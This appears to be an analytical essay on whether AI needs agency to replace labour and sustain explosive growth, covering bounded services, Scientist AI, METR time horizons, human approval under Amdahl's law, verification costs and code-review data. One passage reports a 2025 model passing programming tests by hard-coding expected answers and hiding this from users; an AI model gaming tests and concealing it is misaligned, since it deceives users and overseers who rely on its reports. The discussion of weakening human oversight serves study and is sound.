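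| System | Finishes work without human time? | Plans over many steps? | Pursues goals across tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation service | Yes, if readers use the translation as it is | No | No |
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes for the prediction, no for the laboratory work that follows | No | No |
| Route planner | No, because someone has to drive | Yes | No |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Yes, within a journey | No |
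| Theorem prover | Yes, once someone has stated the theorem | Yes, within a proof | No |
| Coding agent | Yes, unless someone reviews the code | Yes | No, it stops when the program works |
| AI running a company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a system plans does not determine whether it replaces labour. A route planner and a self-driving car may plan the same journey, but only the car does the driving. A translation service can replace a translator without planning anything.

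Hadfield and Koh illustrate the last row with a challenge proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. An AI receives $100,000 and has a few months to make $1 million on a retail website. OpenAI's five-stage scale of AI progress puts agents that can work for several days at the third stage, and AI that can function as a whole organisation at the fifth.

For growth to stay explosive, machines must eventually work autonomously in nearly every essential task. Not all of them need to plan, just as not every assembly-line worker does. But scheduling the line and deciding what to do when it breaks down are also essential tasks, and they require planning. The case for needing agents depends mainly on tasks like these.

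### Automation by bounded services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could eventually do almost any work without a general-purpose agent. He pictures a large collection of services that each do one kind of task with limited resources and then stop. A translation service might know a lot about history, psychology and chemistry but would use that knowledge only to translate.

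The collection can grow because developing a new service is itself a service. A development system would take a description of the task, choose components, train them on suitable data and test the result. Other services would look for better components and training methods, which would improve the development system. AI would then speed up AI development without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler sees no obvious bound on how much progress each hour of human effort could yield. In the earlier model of research, the tool multiplier T would then have no obvious ceiling.

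Even planning can be a bounded service, as in Drexler's example of an engineering design system. One part discusses with the customer what to build, another turns the answers into technical specifications, and a third generates possible designs, simulates them and scores the results. The system's work ends with a design, and people choose whether to build it.

Drexler argues for automation without a general agent, not for an economy of tools. He distinguishes people who take part in research, and may delay it, from people who set its aims or monitor it from outside. AI services do the research without waiting for anyone. Some of these services may be agents, which he regards as useful products of AI development but not necessary parts of it. He sees no need for a single system that has every skill, improves itself and pursues open-ended goals. The economy he describes involves a lot of autonomy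 and planning, but it does not require any system to have lasting goals.

It is less clear that such an economy would grow explosively. Drexler expects people to stay closely involved in turning new AI technology into products, because that involvement makes the products suit their users. But output consists of those products, and in the earlier example with σ at 1 and 1−φ at 3, automating all research did not make growth explode while machines did only a third of production tasks.

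Drexler also argued that a general agent would be harder to build than the services, because it would need all their abilities in one system. Language models have weakened this argument, since a single model can translate, summarise documents and write code. Firms still adapt general models to particular jobs, as he would expect, but they no longer have to train a new model for each one.

Others think tools and agents will specialise. They argue that predicting a fixed body of text turns computing power into knowledge more efficiently than learning by trial and error, which is slow. A large predictive model could therefore supply nearly all the intelligence, and a thin extra layer could turn it into a chatbot or an agent. This is a plausible account of how developers produce AI's abilities, but it has little bearing on how much human labour is left, because a coding agent can finish a program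 without a programmer even if little of its training involved acting. If the view is right, turning a good tool into an agent would also take little extra work.

### A scientist without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a more specific alternative called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to calculate the probability that a given answer to a question is correct. The inference machine keeps no memory from one question to the next, and its training does not reward it for any effect its answers have on the world.

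The system can also choose experiments. For each possible experiment, it repeatedly picks one of its theories and works out what result that theory would predict, to estimate how much a real result would reduce its uncertainty. It then favours the most informative experiments. For example, suppose two theories about a new fertiliser are equally likely, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. One theory gives a trial a 90 percent chance of success, and the other gives it a 10 percent chance. After one trial, the theory that fits the result better has a probability of 90 percent, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The trial therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.53 bits. If both theories gave the trial the same chance of success, it would not reduce the uncertainty at all.

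This is a good answer to the claim that only a system with goals can decide what to investigate next, because the calculation needs a set of theories and their probabilities, but no preference about which theory turns out to be true. However, in Bengio and colleagues' proposal, people run or simulate the experiments and return the data. Scientist AI used this way would affect growth much as the perfect oracle did, whose effect was limited because people still had to do the laboratory work.

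Robots could run the experiments instead. If the AI chose each experiment, a robot carried it out and the results went directly back to the AI, the whole system would be an agent, though perhaps a safe one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that narrow agents could drive cars or operate robotic equipment for drug discovery, with Scientist AI checking whether any proposed action might cause harm.

In a later example of this supervisory role, from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic system proposes installing a software patch and a non-agentic predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The predictor makes the agent safer to use, but the agent does the work that would otherwise take human time.

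*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a way to train a predictor that does not steer events through its predictions. The training process treats possible consequences symmetrically, so that nothing in it favours one future over another. The paper gives the example of a system that moves towards a fixed target by pushing right when it is below the target and left when it is above. A predictor that fully met the symmetry condition could not steer in this way towards a target that broke the symmetry.

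A thermostat makes this kind of correction, and so does a manager who speeds up a late project and slows down one that is running over budget. A disinterested predictor could forecast the effect of each option, but a person or another program would have to keep track of the target and choose among them. Separating prediction from control may be very valuable for safety, but someone or something still has to do the work of control.

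### Coordination and breakdowns

Suppose machines do all the work in an economy except coordination, which includes scheduling, making sure that parts fit together and deciding what to do when something goes wrong. Coordination would then be a weak link, but it might take a long time to limit growth. If coordination makes up 5 percent of tasks in the earlier task example with σ at 0.5, unlimited machines for everything else could raise output to 240 times today's level, enough for almost 21 years of growth at 30 percent a year. At σ = 0.3, the ceiling would be about 43 times today's output, enough for 14 years.

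That calculation assumes that coordination remains 5 percent of tasks, which it might not. Ten teams form 45 pairs that may need to consult each other, while 100 teams form 4,950. Companies avoid most of this consultation by dividing themselves into departments, and markets avoid a good deal more. A bakery can buy flour at the market price without knowing farmers' plans, so some coordination needs no human or AI planner. But prices have to reflect what people want, and Hadfield and Koh warn that they might not if AI systems that shop for people share a bias.

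Breakdowns are harder to deal with in advance. An automatic process needs no agent if its designers have foreseen everything that can happen. Suppose making a product takes 50 automated steps, each step fails once in 100 times, and a person fixes every fault. On average, a person has to step in once for every two products. To make 100 times as many products with the same staff, the firm could reduce faults from 1 in 100 steps to 1 in 10,000, or use an agent that fixed 99 percent of the faults itself.

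Greater reliability can therefore remove some of the need for autonomous agents. For output to grow by 30 percent a year with the same staff, faults per unit of output would have to fall by about 23 percent a year, which may be possible for a mature product. But new products bring faults that nobody has seen before. An explosively growing economy would probably change its products and methods constantly, so people would have a lot of work to do redesigning and repairing its processes.

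This makes a strong case that AI must take over coordination and repair for explosive growth to last. The case is weaker for a short burst of explosive growth, during which people might manage these tasks with tools.

### Whether acting improves learning

Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that, besides saving human time, systems that can act will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from.

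Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a researcher wants to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. Testing temperatures at random would take about 1,000 tests, while testing the middle of the remaining range each time would take ten. Branwen cites a theoretical result of this kind, in which the number of examples needed falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

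He also gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It began by learning to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it better than any human, partly because it reached positions that never appeared in the human games. A robot arm learning to grip objects also has to learn from its own attempts, because random movements would include hardly any successful grips. The arm has to try its best guess, see what happens and try again.

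Tools can still have much of the advantage, because Branwen uses "action" very broadly. His examples include a neural network choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem and which examples to train on. An AI can do all of this inside a computer before giving a person an answer. An AI that learned by acting also does not have to act when people use it. AlphaGo trained inside a computer, and the finished program could suggest moves to a human player.

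The argument is strongest for experiments in the physical world. Even there, choosing the next test is separate from running it, as Scientist AI shows, and a tool that cut 1,000 melting tests to ten would save people a great deal of work. But somebody would still have to run the ten tests in sequence. If a robot arm needs thousands of attempts to learn, having a person approve each movement would make learning far too slow.

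Branwen also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool, so an agent with enough data to learn when acting helps should do at least as well as a tool. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. In translation, where the work is producing text, the difference might be close to zero.

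### Whether goals must outlast the task

An AI that runs a business for a month will meet situations that its instructions do not cover. Hadfield and Koh compare this with a problem economists see in contracts, which can never specify what each side should do in every circumstance. A human manager fills the gaps with a general understanding of what the owners want. An AI that worked without asking for guidance would need something similar, which is the best reason to think that replacing managers requires goals as well as skills.

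However, the goals could belong to the owners rather than the AI: they could write down what they want, and a fresh copy of the AI could read the document at the start of each task. Drexler suggests training separate models on books, news and law to predict what people would approve of. A planning service could then consult such a model whenever its instructions didn't cover a situation. No component would have a goal that outlasted its task, though the company as a whole would go on pursuing profit.

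From the outside, such a company might be hard to tell from one run by a single agent. Drexler acknowledges that no clear line separates agents from other systems, and that services working together could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. The two arrangements could differ considerably in safety, but they would be the same in a growth model.

Training AI to do longer tasks might produce lasting goals even if the tasks don't require them. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AI becomes more driven as developers train it to be more effective, and that longer tasks demand more initiative. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of writing a general solution. Users reported that the model hid this from them.

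Drexler expects the opposite. If developers reward a system only for doing a limited task well and cheaply, anything else it does wastes resources, so better training should make it more focused. The cheating fits this account fairly well. The model pursued the narrow objective of passing the tests and ignored what the user wanted, which is a serious fault but not a lasting goal. Concealing the cheating is harder to explain this way. Neither example shows that lasting goals make a system better at its work.

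AI systems' goals could still determine who benefits from growth. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or more copies of itself. Some machines tend to copy themselves too much, and buyers cannot perfectly distinguish them from the others. These machines spread until all economic activity consists of AI making more AI, and people consume nothing. Because gross world product includes investment in new machines, such an economy could in principle grow explosively. The machines would need only a tendency to multiply, not a plan or a wish to harm anyone.

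### From advice to action

A good enough tool might end up being used as an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best way to achieve a goal with the money, staff and equipment available. The AI is part of that equipment, and may be better at carrying out the plan than any of the staff. The best plan could then be to let the AI pursue the goal itself.

This argument assumes, without showing, that AI does the work better than people. Where people are better, a good tool will recommend using people. Even if it recommends an agent, the user can refuse or ask for the best plan that people can carry out. The argument does show that if agents were much more productive than tools, an excellent adviser would keep pointing this out.

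A tool might also hide the option inside a complicated plan, or exaggerate its benefits. Drexler describes a way to train the tool that wouldn't reward this. Suppose plan A is worth $100 to the client if followed, but the client would follow it only half the time. Plan B is worth $80, but is appealing enough that the client would follow it nine times in ten. A system trained to maximise results would recommend plan B, which is worth $72 on average, against $50 for plan A. A system trained to maximise results assuming the client follows its advice would recommend plan A, because being persuasive wouldn't improve its score. Drexler adds that competition may favour appealing advice anyway, as it does with news.

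It takes no trickery, however, for a user to turn an oracle into an agent:

1. A program asks the oracle what to do next to achieve a goal.
2. The program carries out the answer, for example by sending an order to a supplier.
3. It adds the result to the next question.
4. It repeats these steps until the goal is reached or the money runs out.

Bengio and colleagues accept that this would make Scientist AI an agent, and that people might do it for military or economic purposes. They propose security measures, laws, and a second copy of the system to block dangerous answers. They also warn that asking the system for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents even before anyone automates the rest.

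The program in these steps could be very short, since nearly all the intelligence is in the oracle. The oracle and the agent differ in the surrounding software, as do a chatbot and a coding agent built on the same model. Whether AI must be agentic to replace labour therefore depends mostly on the kind of work. It can replace people in work such as translation without being an agent, but when a job consists of choosing one action after another in response to events, any system that does it without a person is an agent by definition, even if every component is a tool. It is still uncertain how much work is of this second kind and how well AI can do it.

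### How long AI can work alone

METR estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI model working by itself succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

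The recent figures are rough. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. It also does not consider its June estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust. The trend is much clearer than the latest values. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in a little over two years.

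An AI model with a horizon of 16 hours fails half the time at tasks of that length, so it cannot be trusted with two days' work. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour, it would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks of about five hours, and 99 percent of the time at tasks of about 14 minutes. It would have practically no chance of finishing a 2,000-hour project.

AI that is cheap enough could complete very long projects with its present horizon if something reliably caught its mistakes. Suppose a project consists of 125 blocks of 16 hours, and a check after each block shows whether it has succeeded. If half of all attempts fail and have to be restarted, each block takes two attempts on average, and the project takes about twice as much AI work as it would without failures. But someone has to divide the project into blocks that fit together and recognise when one has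 failed.

The length of a task is also an imperfect measure of how much planning it requires. Translating a long novel may take a person several months, but it can be done page by page. When a machine keeps stopping, finding out why may take only an afternoon, even though each test depends on the result of the last. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where an AI can often check a program by running it, so progress on them may overstate how soon AI will manage work in which success is harder to recognise.

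Research is work of that kind. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of other people's work on their own questions. Still, the agents had no trouble working without people. Their research wasn't good enough, and more autonomy alone would not have improved it.

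Evidence on running a business is older. Hadfield and Koh report that the best model of 2024 scored only 33 percent better than guessing on tests of strategic economic reasoning, and that almost all the models in another study did barely better than guessing on problems about maximising profit. Current models are far more capable, so these scores are weak evidence of what AI could do in a company now. They do suggest that carrying out a long series of actions and knowing which actions are worth taking are separate abilities. A firm that replaced its managers with AI would need both.

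## How far human approval limits growth

A firm can let AI do the work and have a person approve each result before it takes effect, which is a middle option between AI that advises people and AI that replaces them. As long as a person approves every action, the AI is not an agent. This setup could still save far more human time than the perfect oracle, which only answered questions. How much growth it could support depends on how long the approvals take.

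### Amdahl's law

Suppose a piece of work takes one unit of time, and people account for a share h of it. AI then does everything else k times as fast. The work now takes h + (1 − h)/k, so the speed-up is

1 / [h + (1 − h)/k]

As k rises, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/h but never exceeds it. This is Amdahl's law, which Branwen applied to trading programs. If h is 10 percent, even instant AI could make the whole job only ten times as fast. AI that is ten times as fast makes the job 5.3 times as fast, and AI that is a hundred times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast.

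A tenfold rise in output would be enough for almost nine years of growth at 30 percent a year. But the tenfold figure assumes that everyone who used to do the automated steps can switch to approving. If only the present approvers have the necessary expertise, and they already spend all their time approving, faster AI would not raise output.

### The growth condition

Firms can run many AI systems at once, so growth depends more on how many human hours each job requires than on how long the job takes. If a workforce supplies H hours a year and each unit of output requires u of those hours, output is H/u. With a constant workforce, output can grow by 30 percent a year only if u falls by about 23 percent a year (to 1/1.3 of its previous value).

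| Years of growth at 30 percent | Output (today = 1) | Human time for work that takes eight hours today |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 | 2 hours 9 minutes |
| 10 | 13.8 | 35 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | 2,620 | 11 seconds |

In the richest economies, the human time needed to produce each unit of output now falls by about 2 percent a year. Explosive growth would require it to fall more than ten times as fast.

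After 20 years, an approver would review about 190 pieces of work in an eight-hour day, each of which would once have taken a person a full day to produce. That leaves two and a half minutes for each piece, long enough to read about 600 words. That may be plenty for a routine order, but nobody could check the design of a bridge in that time.

Approval gives people control only if the approver would notice bad work and reject it. Suppose one proposal in 20 is bad. For every 200 proposals submitted, an approver who catches nine in ten of the bad ones lets one through, while an approver who accepts everything lets through all ten. In the second case, the firm gets the same results as it would from an agent, but it gets them later and can hold a person responsible for them.

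People could instead approve larger pieces of work. A manager who approves a production plan that lists every order has still approved each action. If the plan gives only a target and a budget, the AI chooses the orders itself, which makes it an agent. Human approval could therefore support explosive growth for some years. But unless checking becomes much easier, people would eventually either approve work too hastily to control it or approve plans so broad that the AI would be an agent.

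### Verification as the limit on growth

The theory of growth in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) is that as AI makes most work cheap to do, growth will depend on people's capacity to verify the results.

They compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is

expert's wage × waiting time / expert's experience

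The waiting time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor in new companies may wait years. Experience reduces the cost of checking because an expert can often anticipate the outcome, but experts are expensive. If doubling the checker's experience halves the time needed but triples the wage, checking costs one and a half times as much.

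Firms automate a task when AI costs less than a human worker, and people check the result when doing so costs less than the task's checking budget. Tasks then fall into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

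Output depends on capital, technology and effective labour, which is

(experience × checking hours)^(1−α) × (other human hours + v × AI labour)^α

Here v is the share of AI labour in the safe zone. The rest adds nothing to useful output and consumes resources.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that AI's abilities will outgrow people's capacity to check them. They expect pay to shift from measurable work, however skilled, to work that can't be measured and to accepting liability for what AI does. Fewer people may be able to check AI, because firms automate the junior jobs in which people gain experience, and experts turn their knowledge into data that trains their replacements. Keeping AI aligned with human intentions would require continual maintenance, and firms would profit from using unchecked AI while other people bore much of the risk. At worst, this would produce a "Hollow Economy",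 where measured output soars but much of it does not do what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues therefore reject Restrepo's conclusion that the economy would do just as well without human workers.

The hollow economy complicates the claim that checking limits growth. Gross world product counts what buyers pay for, so unchecked work could raise measured growth until people found its faults. A shortage of people to check work would limit growth in useful output, but it would limit measured growth only if buyers or regulators insisted on checks.

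Catalini and colleagues write that the value people get from AI is "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth", but their production function has no such cap. For simplicity, they set the elasticity of substitution σ between checking and other work at 1. If the two kinds of work have equal weight (α = 0.5) and the amount of checking is fixed, 100 times as much other work raises effective labour tenfold, and 10,000 times as much raises it 100-fold. If σ were 0.5 instead, effective labour could never more than double.

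Catalini and colleagues point out that someone who can judge one agent's output may not have time to judge a hundred. Yet in the production function, adding AI workers to a task in the safe zone doesn't require more checking hours. If experience, wages and checking budgets stay the same, more computing power can enlarge that zone but not shrink it. So the gap between what AI can do and what people can check could widen even as the share of AI work that is safe to use rose.

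The cost formula also counts waiting as work. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the expert remains liable until the outcome is known. But waiting ten years for a result takes hardly any of the expert's time, so long delays increase risk more than they reduce the number of things people can check.

These problems don't affect Amdahl's law, which assumes only that each piece of work takes some minimum amount of human time. But the limit it places on output may be far above today's level. Catalini and colleagues write that even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent of human oversight would prevent a singularity. If that 1 percent were a share of working time, output could still rise 100-fold, enough for 17 years of explosive growth.

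### Cheaper ways to check

The most common reply is that AI can check AI. Suppose one piece of work in ten contains a serious error, and an AI checker misses one error in ten. One checker leaves errors in 1 percent of the work, and two independent checkers leave errors in 0.1 percent. If instead every checker misses the same fifth of the errors, at least 2 percent of the work remains faulty however many checkers the firm uses. Catalini and colleagues expect AI systems to miss many of the same errors. Using models from different developers might reduce the overlap, though models trained on similar data could still make similar mistakes.

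AI review has not clearly relieved human reviewers in software. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey of developers with interviews, finds no support for the claim that AI review solves the problem of having too much to review. This does not show that AI review is useless, because the interviews suggest that teams with too much to review are more likely to adopt it.

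Even excellent AI checkers would not make tools sufficient for explosive growth. When one AI does the work and another approves it, no person approves the individual actions, so the combined system is an agent. People would still set the standards and settle cases where the checkers disagreed.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A simple program can check that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, for example, so a mathematician can trust a proof of a million steps without reading it. She only has to make sure that the theorem states what she meant and decide what to do with it. In such cases, AI can do more and more work for each hour of human time and remain a tool. But few products can be checked this way. Even if a program proves that software meets its specification, people have to judge whether the specification describes what customers need.

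People can also check a sample. If an inspector picks 299 items at random and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the items are faulty. The same 299 checks are enough for a batch of ten thousand or ten million, so human time per item can keep falling as output grows, as the growth condition requires.

Sampling works best for large numbers of similar items whose faults do limited damage. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one item in a million is faulty, an inspector would need to check about three million. Each new product would need a new sample, and an explosively growing economy would probably introduce new products constantly. When the items are an AI's actions, those outside the sample take effect without human approval, so the AI is an agent. People would still choose the standard, inspect the sample and decide what to do about any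 faults in it.

### What happened to code review

Software developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

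To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5 by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company also had unusually favourable conditions, including unlimited budgets for AI tools.

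The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

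Developers worked only about one more day a month, so the human time behind each pull request roughly halved in just over a year. This decline is more than twice as fast as the growth condition requires, although a pull request is only a step towards a finished product. The company achieved this speed partly by checking less. Among pull requests that still received written comments from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from 63 hours before the increase in volume.

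Quality did not suddenly collapse. The company did not undo a larger share of changes, and developers did not do disproportionately more bug fixing after submitting AI-written code. Perhaps much of the earlier review was unnecessary, or the damage takes longer to appear. He and his colleagues note that their measures miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in human attention, based on 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the share of pull requests that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code, even on work with no sign of AI. Part of the decline may therefore have other causes,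 or reviewers with more to read may be reading everything less carefully.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain from AI reaches finished software. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, they matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves together, and a release is a version published for users.

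| Measure of output | Tools that complete lines of code | Agents working under a developer's supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 percent | 741 percent |
| Files changed | 51 percent | 187 percent |
| Commits | 36 percent | 109 percent |
| Pull requests | 11 percent | 65 percent |
| Projects worked on | 14 percent | 26 percent |
| Releases | 10 percent | 20 percent |

Adding agents that work unattended brings the total increase to about 180 percent for commits and 50 percent for projects, but only 30 percent for releases. The unattended agents add nothing to the increase in releases because they could not publish releases themselves, so the gap is partly due to what developers had allowed agents to do.

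In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI's work is useful only to the extent that people review it, unless it is good enough to need no review. From the line-completion tools, they estimate that σ between the output of one stage and human effort at the next is about 0.25. Applying their formula to every later stage, with human effort there held fixed, implies that an unlimited supply of free code would increase releases by only about 9 percent.

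That calculation probably understates what AI can achieve. Developers can shift their time from writing code to reviewing and releasing it, and newer agents help with those later stages too. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylised, and they find that agents increase pull requests by much more than the function predicts from the agents' effect on lines of code alone. The bottleneck is moving towards the final stages as AI improves.

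Human approval is only one possible cause of the small increase in releases. Developers also have to decide what to build, and customers have to want it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Either the additional apps were poor or people needed more time to find them, and faster approval would not have solved either problem.

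### How often long tasks need help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. If success is hardest to judge in tasks that need the most guidance, the figures understate how much help agents need.

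The length of interventions also matters more than their number. If a six-hour task needs two minutes of human help, then under Amdahl's law people could complete up to 180 times as many tasks in the same working hours. If it needs an hour of help, the limit is six times as many. OpenAI's figures do not distinguish between these cases. They also leave out the time people spend choosing projects and judging results, which would have to fall just as fast for growth to stay explosive.

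## Who gains when AI can work on its own

Whether AI can work without people affects what people earn as well as how much the economy produces. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) compare two versions of the same AI. The autonomous version can take on work by itself, while the advisory version is a tool that can only advise the people who take on the work. Output is higher with the autonomous version, but the least knowledgeable people earn more with the advisory one.

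### Workers and solvers

The model covers knowledge work, such as drafting contracts or answering customers' questions. Each person has a level of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1 and can attempt one job per period. Each job contains a problem whose difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1. People whose knowledge exceeds the difficulty solve the problem and produce one unit of output. Otherwise they produce nothing, so z is also the share of problems a person can solve alone.

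Firms can do better by dividing people into workers, who attempt the jobs, and solvers, who help when workers get stuck. Each request for help takes up a fraction h of a solver's period, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A solver can therefore support n workers of knowledge z, where

h × n × (1 − z) = 1

Suppose h is 0.5. Workers who know nothing need help with every problem, so a solver can support only two. Workers who can solve half the problems alone need help half as often, so a solver can support four. The most knowledgeable people become solvers, because a solver's knowledge improves the output of a whole team.

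Ide and Talamàs then add an AI that firms can copy as often as the supply of compute allows. Every copy has the same knowledge. A copy of an autonomous AI can be a worker, a solver or a producer that works alone, while a copy of an advisory AI can only be a solver for human workers.

### The same AI with and without autonomy

Suppose the AI can solve 85 percent of problems and h is again 0.5. Two workers who know nothing and use the AI as their solver produce 2 × 0.85, or 1.7, on average. How much of this they keep depends on the rent on compute, which is what a firm pays to use one copy of the AI for the period.

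If the AI can only advise, and there is more compute than people can use for advice, competition among the owners of idle compute drives the rent to zero. The two workers keep the whole 1.7, or 0.85 each. If the AI is autonomous, any copy can produce 0.85 by working alone, so no owner will accept a lower rent. After paying 0.85 for their solver, the two workers have 0.85 left, or 0.425 each.

Autonomy has the opposite effect on a person who can solve every problem, because it gives that person cheap workers to supervise. An AI worker gets stuck on only 15 percent of jobs, so one such person can support 13.3 AI workers. Together they produce 13.3 units, of which renting the AI workers takes 11.3 and the person keeps 2. Advisory AI can't do the routine work, and it competes with knowledgeable people in giving advice.

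The table compares the two versions with an economy that has no AI. The rents and the least knowledgeable person's pay with AI come directly from Ide and Talamàs's formulas. The other figures are new calculations from their model, assuming that people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that there is enough compute for three copies of the AI per person.

| | No AI | Advisory AI | Autonomous AI |
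|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| Pay of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Rent on the compute for one copy | – | 0 | 0.85 |
| Total output per person | 0.69 | 0.87 | 3.26 |

The economy with autonomous AI produces almost four times as much as the one with advisory AI, but average pay is lower because 78 percent of output goes to the owners of compute. People with mid-level knowledge can earn less than they would with no AI. Someone who knows exactly as much as the AI would earn 1.00 without it but 0.85 once it can work alone, because a copy of the AI is a perfect substitute for them.

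Ide and Talamàs prove that the ranking does not depend on these numbers. Output is always strictly higher with autonomy. Unless the AI knows so little that nobody would consult it, the least knowledgeable people do best with advisory AI, and the most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI than with advisory AI.

The model's result for output is close to true by definition, because firms can always use autonomous AI only for advice. Branwen's proof that agents can't be worse than tools is similar. The model's contribution is its account of who receives the extra output.

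### Why spare compute lies idle

Advisory AI needs a person to advise. In the example, people who know nothing consult it about every job, and people consult it less often the more they know. Anyone whose knowledge is above about 0.73 prefers a human adviser, because the AI can add too little to what they already know. Advising people keeps only 0.23 copies of the AI busy for each person in the economy. With three copies per person, more than nine tenths of the compute is idle, and doubling the supply would add nothing to output. If the AI were autonomous, each further copy would add 0.85 to output.

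As in the growth models, autonomy lets an economy add to its workforce by buying computers, whereas the gains from advice are limited by the number of people who can act on it. In this model each person attempts only one job per period, so even perfect advice could not raise output per person above 1. That maximum is 44 percent higher than output without AI, a gain that an economy growing at 30 percent a year would achieve in less than two years.

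The ceiling doesn't account for the time that tools can save. In the model, advice makes people more likely to succeed at a job but never makes the job shorter. A real AI assistant can draft a contract in minutes, which lets a lawyer take on more contracts. If every job took a tenth of the time, the ceiling would be ten times as high, and output could keep growing for as long as tools kept saving more time.

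The model can't show whether they would. It holds compute and the knowledge of people and AI fixed, so it can compare levels of output but not growth rates. It also leaves out how rents affect the amount of compute the economy builds, although a rent of zero would give developers little reason to supply more.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The zero rent depends on abundant compute. Firms that sell AI assistants charge for them, so zero is best seen as an extreme case. Ide and Talamàs report that their comparison of the two versions also holds, with some qualifications, when compute is much scarcer.

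They also assume that the AI is not superhuman, meaning some problems remain too hard for it. If it could solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people would be worse off than without AI. Their gains from autonomous AI could therefore be temporary if AI keeps improving.

Nobody is unemployed in the model, because there are always more jobs than people and AI can attempt. Ide and Talamàs also consider an economy with so much compute that jobs run out. Everyone who knows less than the AI then loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people specialise in the problems that AI cannot solve.

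In the model, firms have at most two layers, so a worker can pass a problem on only once. With more layers, workers could ask an advisory AI first and take only the problems it couldn't solve to a human expert. Each expert could then support more workers. The most knowledgeable people would still prefer autonomous AI, because it also does routine work for them.

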